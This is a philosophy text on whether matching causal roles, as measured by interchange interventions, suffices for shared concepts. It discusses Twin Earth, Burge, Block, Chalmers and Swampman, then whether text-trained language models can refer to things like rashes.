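A close match between large systems is still good evidence that they are about the same things, if we know something about how they arose. Roads and Love explain the agreement between text and pictures by saying that both reflect the same world. Two unconnected systems of 300 concepts would be very unlikely to match so well. But this inference depends on the systems' causal history as well as on the relations within them. Goldstone and Rogosky acknowledge that their program can match two people's concepts of mushrooms without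 showing that either concept refers to mushrooms.

Interchange interventions have an advantage here because researchers choose the inputs and know what they describe. In the equality task, they can identify the state for "alike" by giving the network two identical items. The known inputs serve the same purpose as the correct match that Goldstone and Rogosky supplied at the start, but this approach still takes the content of the inputs for granted.

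## Identical speakers in different surroundings

The permutation argument keeps the world the same and changes how we interpret a thinker's concepts, whereas Putnam's best-known thought experiment changes the world around an identical thinker.

### Twin Earth

Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, imagines a planet, Twin Earth, that is almost exactly like Earth. Its people speak English, but the liquid they call "water" has a long chemical formula, which Putnam shortens to XYZ, instead of H₂O. It tastes like water, quenches thirst, fills the lakes and falls as rain. If a spaceship from Earth landed there, its crew would assume that "water" meant the same on both planets until they analysed the liquid.

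Putnam then considers 1750, when nobody on either planet knew this chemistry. Oscar on Earth and Twin Oscar on Twin Earth are duplicates, down to the words they say silently to themselves. Whatever Oscar believes about water, Twin Oscar believes about the liquid he calls "water". Yet Putnam argues that Oscar's word "water" applies only to H₂O and Twin Oscar's only to XYZ, as the word does for later speakers on each planet.

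Putnam argues from the way people explain such words. If Oscar points to a glass and says "this is water", he means that other things are water if they are the same liquid as what is in the glass. He assumes the glass contains what people around him usually call "water", and if it turns out to contain gin, he will withdraw the example. It may take a lot of science to find out whether two samples are the same liquid. So if Oscar had come across some XYZ and called it "water", he would have been mistaken, although chemists would have needed about fifty years to discover the mistake.

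The same case yields an argument against the sufficiency thesis for narrow roles, which stop at a system's inputs and outputs:

1. Oscar's and Twin Oscar's states for "water" have the same narrow role.
2. Oscar's state applies to H₂O but not to XYZ, and Twin Oscar's applies to XYZ but not to H₂O.
3. If the two states expressed the same concept, both men could use it to think the same thought about one glass of H₂O, that it contains water.
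4. This thought would be true when Oscar had it and false when Twin Oscar had it, but one thought about one glass can't be both true and false.
5. So the states express different concepts.

### A perfect score on both planets

Suppose that a researcher could carry out interchange interventions on the twins. Each twin sees a bucket and a fireplace, and decides whether to pour the bucket over the fire. The simple model has these variables:

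- W = [the bucket contains water]
- F = [the fire is burning]
- A = [W = 1 and F = 1]

If A = 1, the twin pours. In the base, the bucket contains lamp oil and the fire is burning, so W = 0, F = 1 and A = 0. In the source, the bucket contains the local "water" but the fire is out, so W = 1, F = 0 and A = 0. When the researcher copies the state for W from the source into the base, both W and F are 1, and the model predicts that the twin will pour.

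| Base | Source | Liquid in the source bucket | After the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscar | Oscar | H₂O | pours |
| Twin Oscar | Twin Oscar | XYZ | pours |
| Twin Oscar | Oscar | H₂O | pours |
| Oscar | Twin Oscar | XYZ | pours |

Because the twins are alike inside, swapping a state between them has the same effect as swapping it within one of them. If the simple model fits Oscar perfectly, interchange intervention accuracy is 1.00 in all four rows. The researcher doesn't have to search for an alignment map, since every state in one twin has an exact counterpart in the other. The researcher could also, in principle, test every possible input. Even so, the twins' matching states apply to different liquids.

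Showing each twin the other planet's liquid wouldn't help us decide whether they share a concept. Oscar would go into the same state for a bucket of XYZ as for a bucket of H₂O, and so would Twin Oscar. We could say that both men have a concept that covers both liquids, or that each mistakes a foreign liquid for his own, but either way the two men would respond identically.

### Twins without water

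More than half of a human body is water, so Twin Oscar's body would have to contain XYZ, and the two men couldn't be physically identical. Putnam says his stories don't depend on an identical copy. The argument above needs only the two men's states to play the same role, and a functionalist has little reason to object if XYZ plays the same role in Twin Oscar's cells as H₂O does in Oscar's. Chalmers, in *Twenty-First Excursus*, defines twins as functional duplicates who also have the same conscious experiences, partly to cover Oscar and Twin Oscar.

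Some of Putnam's other examples avoid the problem. Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, but when he said "elm" he referred to elms. On an imagined planet where the words "elm" and "beech" are swapped, Putnam has a molecule-for-molecule duplicate. When the duplicate says "elm", he means beech.

In another example, only an expert can tell aluminium pans from molybdenum ones. The pans on Twin Earth are molybdenum, and people there call that metal "aluminium". Oscar and Twin Oscar could again be in the same state when they use the word, although a metallurgist on either planet could easily tell the metals apart. So the argument doesn't require a whole society to be ignorant of the difference.

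Neural networks are an even simpler case. Suppose a researcher on each planet trains a network to find lakes in photographs, and the two sets of photographs match pixel for pixel. If both networks start with the same weights and receive the photographs in the same order, they will end up identical, even though one learned from pictures of H₂O and the other from pictures of XYZ.

### Arthritis in the thigh

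The thought experiment in Burge's *Individualism and the mental* (1979) changes only how other people use a word. A patient has had arthritis for years and has many ordinary beliefs about it, such as that it stiffens the joints and that it is not as bad as liver cancer. He also believes that he now has arthritis in his thigh. His doctor tells him that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient is surprised, but gives up his belief and asks what might be wrong with his thigh.

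Burge then imagines the patient living in a different community. Up until he tells the doctor about his thigh, he has the same body, history, dispositions and experiences. But in this community doctors and dictionaries also use "arthritis" for various other rheumatoid ailments, including the kind the patient thinks he has in his thigh.

Burge concludes that in the second community the patient has no beliefs about arthritis. The word "arthritis" doesn't mean arthritis there, and it is hard to see how else he could have acquired the concept. Segal, in *Cognitive Content and Propositional Attitude Attributions*, describes Burge as holding that the content of a person's concepts depends partly on the people who share their language. Up to the moment the patient speaks, an interchange test on him would give the same results in both communities.

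### Do the twins' concepts really differ?

One can defend the sufficiency thesis by denying that the twins' concepts differ. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which Oscar and Twin Oscar both use "water" to mean something like "colourless, odourless liquid", and their thoughts are true of both H₂O and XYZ. The evidence offered for this view is that the twins act alike, explain the word alike and react alike when others use it.

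This makes it hard to describe scientific discoveries. People have often mistaken iron pyrites for gold. We would normally say they were wrong, even if they had no way to tell the difference. If their concept had covered everything that looked like gold to them, an expert who told them that pyrites wasn't gold would have been using a different concept rather than correcting them.

The denial is more plausible when little depends on the chemistry. In *Comment on Fodor's 'Cognitive Science and the Twin Earth Problem'*, Putnam (1982) considers how to translate a Twin Earth speaker who says that there is a glass of water on the table. He would use the word "water" and add a footnote about XYZ only if the purpose of the translation required it, as it would for a chemist but not for a waiter. This flexibility doesn't show that the two words are true of the same things, but it does suggest that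 the twins have something important in common.

A similar denial is possible for Burge's patient. Burge calls the last step of the argument an interpretation, and someone could say instead that the patient has the same concept in both communities, one of his own that covers ailments of the thigh as well as the joints. But then he would have been right about his thigh, and the doctor would have corrected only his choice of word. Since he goes on to ask what else might be wrong, he seems to have changed his mind about the disease too. The alternative is more plausible for a stubborn patient who says he doesn't care how doctors use the word.

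### Roles that reach into the world

A defender of the sufficiency thesis can use Harman's wide roles to accept that the concepts differ but deny that their roles are the same. Oscar's concept helps him find, drink and wash in H₂O, while Twin Oscar's helps him do these things with XYZ. If the roles include the liquids, they differ, and the case is not a counterexample to the thesis.

Harman (1999), in *Reasoning, Meaning, and Mind*, argues that the thinker has no natural boundary. The inner part of a role could stop at the skin, the nerve endings, the brain or the central part of the brain. Chalmers mentions the related example of Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and uses a notebook as his memory. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook is part of Otto's mind.

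Harman also compares a concept's role with solubility in water. To describe solubility, we have to mention water and what counts as normal mixing, since temperature and pressure affect how fast things dissolve. Saying how a substance reacts to stimuli at its surface isn't enough. Similarly, Harman thinks we have to mention real food to say what the concept FOOD does. A person who bites into a wax apple has made a mistake, and we learn little from the case about the concept's function. Harman adds that if only inner relations mattered, we could treat a pane of glass as having Albert Einstein's mind, much as a rock counts as running a program in the triviality argument.

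Harman relies on normal conditions to handle an example from Block, in which a traveller from Earth lands in a lake on Twin Earth and radios home that he is surrounded by water. Harman agrees with Putnam that the message is false. It seems true because the traveller is seeing and touching XYZ at that moment, so his concept's role seems to involve XYZ. Harman holds that the role depends on the normal context, which for this traveller is still Earth.

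If the traveller stays for forty years, his normal context presumably changes. Harman accepts a similar result for colour. He holds that someone who adapted perfectly to lenses that reversed all the colours would come to see the sky as blue again, because life with the lenses would have become normal. The traveller's concept could therefore come to refer to something else without his being able to notice, and Harman does not say when this would happen. A brain that forms by chance in empty space may have no normal context at all. Harman says that any answer to what such a brain experiences would be arbitrary, and the same difficulty arises for Swampman, a chance duplicate of a person.

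The Internet Encyclopedia raises another worry, about self-knowledge. If the chemistry of water helps determine the role of WATER, someone who knows no chemistry seems not to know what they are thinking. This conclusion seems too strong, because Oscar can know that he is thinking about water without knowing how it differs from XYZ, just as he can recognize his neighbour without being able to tell him apart from an unknown identical twin.

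More seriously, Block suspects that the outer part of Harman's wide roles is just a theory of reference under another name. To deal with elms, Harman includes experts' use of the word in the role "elm" has for Putnam. To deal with Aristotle, he would apparently have to include a chain of speakers going back to Aristotle himself. If Block is right, wide roles protect the sufficiency thesis but make it much less informative. The original hope was to work out a concept's reference from its role, but a researcher would have to find out the reference first.

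### One shared factor and one that differs

Block's two-factor theory separates narrow role from reference. Suppose that each twin's trousers catch fire beside a swimming pool. Each jumps in, thinking that "water" puts out fires. We should be able to explain both jumps in the same way, even though one man lands in H₂O and the other in XYZ. For Block, the explanation lies in the narrow role that the twins share.

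Block supports this with an imaginary tour bus. Half of the passengers come from each planet, but the two groups don't differ in any relevant way in their genes or in what has reached their senses. If we count beliefs as wide, only half of the passengers believe that water is wet. To explain this difference, a psychologist would have to cite something that had never affected anyone's proteins or nerve connections. This is a good reason for psychology to have a notion of belief that ignores the liquids. Block doesn't deny that wide beliefs exist, and the example doesn't show that they are unreal, since people can also differ in where they were born without any difference in their bodies.

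Fodor and Lepore ask what holds the two factors, role and truth conditions, together. If they are separate, why couldn't a sentence have the role of "water is greenish" but be true if and only if 3 is a prime number? Block replies that everyone who believes in both factors faces this question, whether or not they think the two make up meaning. His reply is fair, but it doesn't answer the question. Until someone answers it, even complete knowledge of a state's narrow role leaves open whether the state is about water or about numbers.

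Toribio (1997), in *Twin Pleas*, argues that the two factors can't be independent, because we need both to explain why people succeed. Oscar drinks because of what he believes, and he manages to quench his thirst because that belief is connected to H₂O. A theory of content should explain how learning creates this connection. Toribio argues mainly against the philosopher Colin McGinn, who treated the factors as fully independent.

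Block links narrow role to reference by comparing "water" with "I". Everyone uses "I" by the same rule, but the rule picks out a different person for each speaker. Block thinks the narrow role of "water" likewise determines a function from a speaker's context to a reference, so if Twin Oscar had grown up on Earth, his word would have referred to H₂O. Toribio finds it hard to see how a role could determine such a function. Whether Oscar is justified in saying "that's water" depends on many of his other beliefs, but what "water" refers to doesn't vary with them. At most, Toribio argues, the role could settle which theory of reference is right for a word, which wouldn't explain how Oscar's abilities connect him with a particular liquid.

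A test of Oscar's inner states would be useful to a researcher even though it couldn't reveal which liquid is in the lakes. It could reveal whether he is ready to stop calling something "water" on learning that it is a different liquid from the one in the lakes. If he is, his concept seems to refer to whatever the lakes contain.

### Narrow content that can be true or false

Jerry Fodor, who also defended a kind of narrow content, accused Block of a "fallacy of subtraction". Taking away the property of being coloured from redness doesn't leave colourless redness, and taking away a thought's relation to the world may not leave content. Block replies that the dispute is only verbal, because narrow meaning need only help to determine meaning. But the Internet Encyclopedia describes a worry that applies to both philosophers' versions. Thoughts are essentially true or false, so a narrow content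 without truth conditions may not really be content.

Chalmers (2002), in *The Components of Content*, tries to meet this worry by giving narrow content truth conditions of its own. Oscar can't work out by reasoning alone whether the liquid in the lakes is H₂O or XYZ. Chalmers calls each fully detailed way things could turn out a "scenario". A scenario also specifies who the thinker is and what time it is, because a single world could contain both planets. The narrow content of a thought is the way it divides scenarios into those that would make it true and those that would make it false. If Oscar accepted that his lakes had always contained XYZ, he should conclude that water is XYZ. Twin Oscar should conclude the same, so their thoughts divide the scenarios in the same way.

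Thoughts also have a second kind of content, which concerns how things might have been. Since water is in fact H₂O, Oscar should say that if the lakes had contained XYZ, they would have contained something that only resembled water. This table gives what WATER picks out in each case:

| Liquid in the lakes | Either twin, if this is how things are | Oscar, if this is how things might have been | Twin Oscar, if this is how things might have been |
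|---|---|---|---|
| H₂O | H₂O | H₂O | XYZ |
| XYZ | XYZ | H₂O | XYZ |

The second column is the narrow content that the twins share. It explains why they reason alike, and it can be true or false, so it isn't "content in name only". But the twins differ in the other two columns, so they share only one component of a concept. A defender of the sufficiency thesis can still hold that having the same causal role is enough for sharing that component.

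Chalmers's account also depends on being able to describe a scenario in neutral terms. If the description said that the lakes contained "water", the twins would understand it differently. So some concepts must have the same reference for both twins.

### Which concepts can vary between twins?

Chalmers has a test for such concepts. An expression is "Twin-Earthable" if someone could use it, without deferring to other people's usage, while a twin used the corresponding expression with a different extension. "Water" is Twin-Earthable because Oscar's word refers to H₂O and Twin Oscar's to XYZ. "Zero" apparently isn't, because when Oscar counts the buckets in an empty shed, he gets zero whichever liquid the buckets would have held.

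The condition about deference excludes cases like Burge's. In a community that used "zero" for a different number, a twin who deferred to experts about the word's meaning might refer to that number. The reference of almost any word could vary in this way, so the test would be useless if it counted such uses.

The definition of a twin matters too. Justin Fisher imagines creatures called pulselings, whose brains work properly only if cosmic rays strike them every hundredth of a second. For a moment, a pulseling could be a physical duplicate of a creature from a place without the rays, even if one was driving a car and the other was playing the saxophone. Chalmers accepts that even the meaning of "and" could differ between such duplicates. But they are not twins in his sense, because the rays give their states different effects. Their states therefore play different causal roles, so this case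 doesn't threaten the sufficiency thesis either.

Here is how some examples come out:

| Concept | Can it vary between twins? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| WATER, GOLD, CAT | Yes | Their extensions depend on which substances or animals are around the thinker |
| LONDON | Yes | The twin's city is a different city |
| ARTHRITIS | Yes, for someone who defers | The community's usage fixes the extension |
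| AND, ZERO, TWO | Apparently not | The same inferences and counting rules work in any surroundings |
| FRIEND, BACHELOR, CAUSE | Disputed | Chalmers thinks their core uses can't vary, but some people suggest that everything outside logic and mathematics can |
| BLUE | Disputed | On Harman's view, the brain state for seeing blue here could be the state for seeing yellow elsewhere |
| GOOD | Disputed | Philosophers disagree about a moral version of Twin Earth |

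SAME seems to belong with AND and ZERO, though it is not one of Chalmers's examples. Two glasses of XYZ are alike in the same sense as two glasses of H₂O.

*Twin Earth, Dry Earth, and Knowing the Width of Water* argues that nobody can establish by reflection alone that the concept of water depends on a speaker's surroundings, because the Twin Earth thought experiment relies on empirical assumptions. Jade illustrates how such an assumption can fail. The stones that people call "jade" turned out to be two different minerals, so we can't say that jade is whatever is the same mineral as the usual samples.

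If the table is right, narrow role is sufficient for some concepts but not others. Two thinkers who match as closely as Chalmers's twins will both have ZERO if either does, but they may not share WATER. The result for ZERO is limited, because twins match in their whole functional organization, whereas an interchange test usually compares a few states in one task. Twins also have the same conscious experiences, so comparing them doesn't settle whether a network that matched a person in function but had no experiences would share a concept such as BLUE.

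### Testing beyond the activations

Changing activations can't distinguish the twins' concepts. Let f be the function that gives a system's next states and outputs for every combination of present states and sensory inputs, including states that a researcher sets by hand. Interchange intervention accuracy depends only on f, the inputs, the alignment map and the simple model. The twins have the same f, so they get the same score whichever inputs, map and model the researcher chooses.

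To detect the difference, a test has to include something outside the twins that differs between the planets. Suppose that the system now includes a lake and a chemist. When someone asks whether a glass contains water, the chemist compares it with a sample from the lake. The simple model is:

- K = the liquid in the lake
- G = the liquid in the glass
- V = [G = K], where 1 means "yes, that's water"

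In the base, the lake is on Earth and the glass contains XYZ, so K is H₂O, G is XYZ and V = 0. In the source, the lake is on Twin Earth and the glass contains H₂O, so V is again 0. If the researcher gives K its value from the source, by filling Earth's lake with XYZ, both K and G are XYZ and the chemist answers "yes". The researcher has not altered Oscar's brain, but the correct use of his word seems to have changed. No swap between the twins' brains could have this effect, because nothing in either brain carries information about whether K is H₂O or XYZ.

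For Burge's patient, the system would have to include doctors and dictionaries. The researcher would change how the doctors used "arthritis" and how the dictionaries defined it, then record whether the patient, after asking his doctor, still said he had it in his thigh.

These tests still need a theory of reference, because a researcher has to decide that the lake matters and that, for example, the colour of the chemist's coat doesn't. The decision is harder for the traveller. When he lands on Twin Earth, K could be the liquid around him or the liquid he grew up with, and the researcher can't determine from the experiment which to use. The chemist can also be wrong, so the verdict is only evidence of what the word applies to.

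Tests on activations remain useful for explaining behaviour. *In Defence of Narrow Mindedness* (1999) argues that states can help explain thoughts with content even if we identify those states without mentioning content or surroundings. A researcher could learn how Oscar gets from seeing a bucket to pouring it over a fire by swapping his states. The researcher would also need to know what is in the lakes to say that Oscar thinks the bucket contains water.

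## Language models that learn about the world through text

Unlike Oscar and Twin Oscar, who drink the liquids they think about, a language model that has learned only from text has never encountered water, skin or anything else that people write about. Suppose such a model makes much the same inferences with the word "rash" as a doctor does. It infers that a rash is on the skin, that a new medicine could have caused it, and that a rash which doesn't fade when a glass is pressed against it may be an emergency. If interchange interventions trace all these answers to one internal state, does the model share our concept RASH?

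### Postage stamps made of glass

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue that conceptual role already gives language models much of what people mean by their words. Many expressions have a meaning but no reference, such as "the king of San Francisco". There is no such king, but people can still reason about where he would live.

Piantadosi and Hill think that even the concept of an ordinary object depends more on its links with other concepts than on reference. A country could make its postage stamps out of clear glass, or make them too small to see, and people would still count them as stamps because someone pays for one and attaches it to a letter to have the letter delivered. So POSTAGE STAMP depends on its links with PAYMENT, LETTER and DELIVERY, and anyone who has these links can work out what counts as a stamp.

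Text contains evidence of how people's concepts are linked because people used those concepts to write it. Piantadosi and Hill compare learning from text to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon, which gravity causes. They add that researchers cannot tell from a model's design or training data alone which meanings it has, and must examine how its internal states relate to one another.

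### The octopus and the coconut

Critics object that inferences among words never connect those words to things in the world. Stevan Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese, so that each definition leads to more unknown words. In a later thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, an octopus taps a telegraph cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages. The octopus can use the word "coconut" appropriately without being able to pick out a coconut.

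In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) distinguish relational grounding, which links words to other words, from referential grounding, which links words to things. They argue that the first can't provide the second, except perhaps for logical words such as "and", which don't refer to things. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) reject even this exception, because an electrical circuit can follow the truth table for AND although its 1s and 0s are only high and low voltages. On their view, a state's role in inference gives it the meaning "and" only if the things it combines are already true or false.

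Piantadosi and Hill reply that the octopus lacks one part of a concept's role but has others. People were in a similar position before they learned that water is H₂O, but the word "water" still meant something to them. On this view, reference is "just one (optional) aspect" of a word's role.

A link to perception and action may be optional for JUSTICE, but RASH is a harder case. In a person, the role of RASH begins with seeing or feeling a rash and ends with scratching it or showing it to a doctor. Even Block's narrow roles run from the senses to the movements of the body. A model that works only with text matches only the middle of this role, so its state and the person's don't have the same role, and the sufficiency thesis doesn't apply.

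The model could still have the concept, since the thesis allows states with different roles to express the same one. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing in early childhood, and it would be strange to say she couldn't understand the word "red". But unlike the model, Keller had touched many of the things she read about.

### What a state is for

Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske developed theories in which a state's content depends on the function its history gave it. These theories start from information: smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it, and a state in a frog's brain carries information about flies in the same way. But information alone can't explain error. In an example from *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026), bees sometimes trigger the frog's state too. If the state represents whatever causes it, it represents flies or bees, and the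 frog never makes a mistake.

A function provides the missing standard. A heart makes noise, but its function is to pump blood, since hearts exist today because past hearts pumped blood. Similarly, the frog's state has the function of detecting flies if it helped the frog's ancestors eat them. When a bee triggers the state, it fails to perform that function. Evolution can provide such a history, and so can learning within one lifetime, which Dretske emphasized.

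This would also help with the network that treats one odd pair of different items as alike. If training shaped the state because the state detected pairs that were alike, we have a reason to call the network's treatment of the odd pair a mistake rather than part of a strange concept.

### Swampman

If history determines content, two systems could be identical now and still differ in what they think about. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by coincidence, producing an exact duplicate of him, called Swampman. Swampman walks to Davidson's house and greets Davidson's friends, but he has never seen the house before, and none of his states has a history.

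Suppose the original man had a rash. Swampman also scratches his arm, says "I have a rash" and asks a doctor for cream. Unlike Twin Oscar, he lives in the same surroundings as the original, so widening the system's boundary in space reveals no difference. But on a purely historical theory, he lacks the concept RASH, at least at first. If that is right, Swampman is a counterexample to the sufficiency thesis.

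A defender could make history part of the role, as Harman's wide roles allow. The roles would then differ, but only because of past events that don't affect what either man's states will do next. A causal role would include a state's history as well as what the state does and would do.

The simpler defence is that Swampman has the concept. He meets every test we would use for anyone else, and the doctor's cream will work on him. This intuition is strong, but someone who relies on it needs another explanation of why his states can be mistaken. The disagreement may also concern only a short period, because Swampman starts to learn as soon as he acts.

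### The same weights by luck

Coelho Mollo and Millière apply the example to networks. Suppose a company trains a language model, and someone else sets a second network's weights at random and happens to get exactly the same numbers. The two networks would give the same answers and score the same on every interchange intervention. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that only the first network's states refer to anything, although even brief further training could begin to give the second network's states functions.

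They also consider a network that learns only to predict the next word, but by luck ends up with the same weights as a model that people have also trained to be accurate. On their theory, the first network can refer only to things that its states gained the function of tracking through learning to predict alone.

| How the network got its weights | Can its state for "rash" refer to rashes, on a historical theory? |
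|---|---|
| Learning to predict words, then feedback on accuracy | Yes, if the feedback covered such topics |
| Learning to predict words only | Only if prediction gave the state that function |
| Chance | No |
| Copying from the first network | Presumably, if copying passes on functions |

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, finds some consequences of historical theories of reference absurd. If a model is already so good that feedback changes none of its weights, it is identical before and after the feedback, but a historical theorist may have to say that it refers only afterward. Developers constantly copy and back up their models, so on such a theory two identical files could differ in meaning because of where they came from.

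Copying is not a serious difficulty for a historical theory, because a copy has its weights as a result of the original's training, much as a child's heart has its function because of what its ancestors' hearts did. The model that feedback left unchanged is a better objection. A historical theorist could reply that selection preserves features as well as changing them, and that feedback would have corrected the model if its answers had been false. But then the difference in meaning depends on corrections that never happened.

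### A word predictor and a medical chatbot

The philosopher Patrick Butlin used a theory of this kind in 2021 to argue that some machines could share our concepts and others couldn't. The argument goes like this:

1. A machine that understands "rash" needs states that refer to rashes. It also has to be able to recombine its states, so that if it can represent a rash on an arm and swelling on a leg, it can represent swelling on an arm.
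2. What a system's states represent depends on the information that the system needs to do its job.
3. A pure next-word predictor has the job of continuing texts. It needs information about which words follow which, so it represents the word "rash" but not rashes.
4. A medical chatbot has the job of working out what is wrong with its users. It does this well only if its information about their bodies is accurate, so it can represent their rashes.
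5. People often acquire a concept by using other people's words, as Burge's patient did with "arthritis". A chatbot can acquire concepts in the same way.
6. So a medical chatbot can share our concept RASH, although it receives only text.

The fifth step doesn't depend on any one theory of how people borrow concepts. If borrowing requires deference, a chatbot can defer. For example, if a user corrects it for calling a marker-pen drawing a tattoo, and it then changes how it uses "tattoo", it is following the word's public meaning. If borrowing instead requires a state that reliably correlates with the thing itself, the chatbot can keep track of headaches by relying on users to report them. Unlike most people, it would know a great deal about headaches without ever having had one.

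An obvious objection to the third step is that language models can answer factual questions. Butlin thinks this doesn't prove much about a pure predictor. It could answer that Richard I was king of England before John because sentences saying so are common, and it would repeat common misconceptions just as readily. Using the predictor later to diagnose patients doesn't support the objection either, because that use played no part in forming the predictor, just as hammering nails played no part in how a shoe used as a hammer got its shape.

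The third step still infers too quickly what a system's parts represent from what the whole system is supposed to do. Natural selection favors frogs only for leaving descendants, but a frog's brain represents flies, because catching flies helps it survive and reproduce. Tracking the world could likewise help a network predict words. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that people can describe one situation in a vast number of ways, so representing the situation may be more efficient for a network than memorizing the descriptions.

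Othello-GPT is a network that learned to predict moves from written records of the board game Othello. Nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board, but it developed states that represent who holds each square. When researchers changed one of these states to represent a square as held by the other player, the network's predictions changed to fit the new position.

Games are an unusually favourable case, as Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge. The list of moves completely determines the position, whereas a patient's description of a rash may be wrong. The example is a good reason to reject the claim that all predictors represent only words, but it is weak evidence about RASH.

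### Training for true answers

Butlin was writing about language models that only predicted text and chatbots that did not exist yet. Companies now make chatbots by training a predictor further, so his distinction applies to two stages in training the same model. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers and the developers adjust the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that if people prefer accurate answers, this training selects internal states because they track the facts. The states then have a function that concerns the world. They can fail to perform it, as a heart can fail to pump, so the model can still make mistakes.

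Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, illustrates the difference by imagining that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" has succeeded if its task is to predict what people write, but failed if its task is to name the capital. Training on text alone supports the first description of the task, because it would reward a common falsehood as much as a truth. Williams thinks that feedback on accuracy can support the second.

 

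The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that it would be odd if a "relatively marginal procedure" at the end of training made the difference between meaning and no meaning, because that procedure isn't what makes language models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that whether a model's answers mean anything doesn't depend on how impressive they are. A simple animal can have meaningful states, and a little training can introduce a new standard of success.

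A more serious worry is that people can reward only what they believe to be true. Someone who hadn't heard about Kraków would prefer the answer "Warsaw", so the model's task might be to agree with the people who judge it. Training on tasks with checkable results avoids part of this problem, because whether a program passes its tests doesn't depend on what anyone believes. But success at programming gives a model's states functions that concern programs rather than skin. On a historical theory, whether the model shares the concept RASH depends on whether any stage of training rewarded it for being right about rashes.

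### Words that come with a history

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen proposed a simpler account of reference in 2024. Suppose Luke has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, and then reads a single sentence saying that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. If Luke repeats it, he says something false about Peano, because Kurt Gödel proved it. So Luke refers to Peano, even though his only belief about him is wrong. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that he can refer to Peano because other people's use of the name traces back to Peano. The words that a language model learns from have such histories too, so its words may refer in the same way.

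In *Language Models and Externalism*, a 2025 reply in *Computational Linguistics*, Ostertag argues that a word's history isn't enough to explain what it refers to. History can explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not to XYZ, because no XYZ was around when people began to use the word. But it can't explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not to oxygen, because oxygen was present wherever water was and so is also part of the word's history.

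Appealing to chemists doesn't easily solve this, because they use "water" for slightly different things in different experiments. Ostertag grants that models could refer if they had the right intentions, or if reference didn't require deference, but doubts that either is true.

The oxygen example is a good objection to relying on history alone, but conceptual role could supply what is missing. People drink water and breathe oxygen, and a language model's inferences reflect the difference. In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Rhee (2026) makes the related proposal that a model's reference is derivative and depends on a whole pattern of relations that the model takes over from human language. If this is right, a model's reference depends on both role and history.

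Saul Kripke, whose theory inspired Mandelkern and Linzen, also required that a speaker who borrows a name intend to use it as others do. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer referring to the emperor. Millière and Buckner describe two ways around this requirement. Koch argues that a model's design substitutes for this intention, because developers build models to continue existing patterns of use. Pepp argues that mechanical repetition is enough.

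### Which bat?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that intentions matter far more widely. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for an animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Most people would judge that she said something false, so her intention seems to determine what "bat" meant, even though everyone around her would naturally take it to mean a cricket bat.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that language models can't have such intentions. A model receives text as numbered fragments, and "bat" gets the same number whichever kind of bat the writer meant. Its training concerns only which fragments follow which. They conclude that its outputs are meaningless, like a sentence-shaped trail that an ant happens to leave in the sand. People learn from these outputs by treating them as if a competent speaker had written them.

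The point about "bat" applies only to the input. As Millière and Buckner explain, a model starts with a generic list of numbers for each fragment, and its layers then adjust the list to fit the context. By the later layers, the two uses of "bat" can have different states. A researcher could copy the state for "bat" from a sentence about caves into one about cricket and see whether the model went on to mention wings.

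Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that Sita intends to talk about the animal if her thought about the animal explains what she says, even if she couldn't put that intention into words. This is partly a causal claim, so interventions could provide evidence for it. They would reply that a model's states aren't thoughts about animals, because endlessly many interpretations fit the same numbers. But then their argument depends on a theory of content, and the model's lack of intentions follows from that theory instead of being an independent reason.

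They also imagine a community whose language has the same sentences as English but very different meanings. A model trained on its texts would end up with the same weights as one trained on English. This shows that the weights alone don't determine what the words mean, but not that the words mean nothing, since Twin Oscar's "water" also has a meaning.

Even if a model's words refer, it may not have the concepts they express. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful, because it preserves what Carson wrote. Nobody thinks the photocopier has the concept PESTICIDE. Unlike a photocopier, a model writes new sentences and has internal states that guide them. To credit it with the concept RASH, we need to know what those states represent, as well as where its words came from.

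### A map that the model uses

Some researchers try to answer the question by studying how a model's activations are arranged. Text-only models arrange colour words somewhat as people arrange colours, and place names in a way that reflects latitude and longitude. Søgaard counts such matches as support for at least a weak kind of reference.

Williams objects that matching structures are too common to establish this. The distances between some states in a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but the frog wouldn't be thinking about asteroids. A match counts only if the system exploits it, which requires two things:

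- **Causal sensitivity:** the relations between the states must affect what the system does.
- **Success relevance:** the system must do better at its task because those relations match the ones in the world.

There is some evidence for the first. Williams describes an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, who found that a model got from "Poland" to "Warsaw" by adding a particular list of numbers to its state. When they added the same list to its state for "China", the model tended towards "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, so this addition is at most part of how the model works.

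The second condition is harder to establish, because words have a structure of their own. A model's map of countries and capitals might match the world only because it matches the way people write about countries and capitals. Williams suggests adjusting the model's states in two alternative ways, either to fit the real capitals more closely or to fit the cities that people mention most. The two adjustments would differ if, for example, "Australia" appears more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra". If fitting the real capitals improves the model's performance more, the model is probably using a map of the world.

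Performance has to mean success at the model's own task, which for a pure predictor is predicting text. Chen and colleagues moved two models' states for cities away from the correct locations, and the models got worse at naming the right countries. Williams points out that these models had learned only to predict text, so the researchers should have measured the probabilities the models assigned to the answers. Chen and colleagues also didn't test the rival map based on words.

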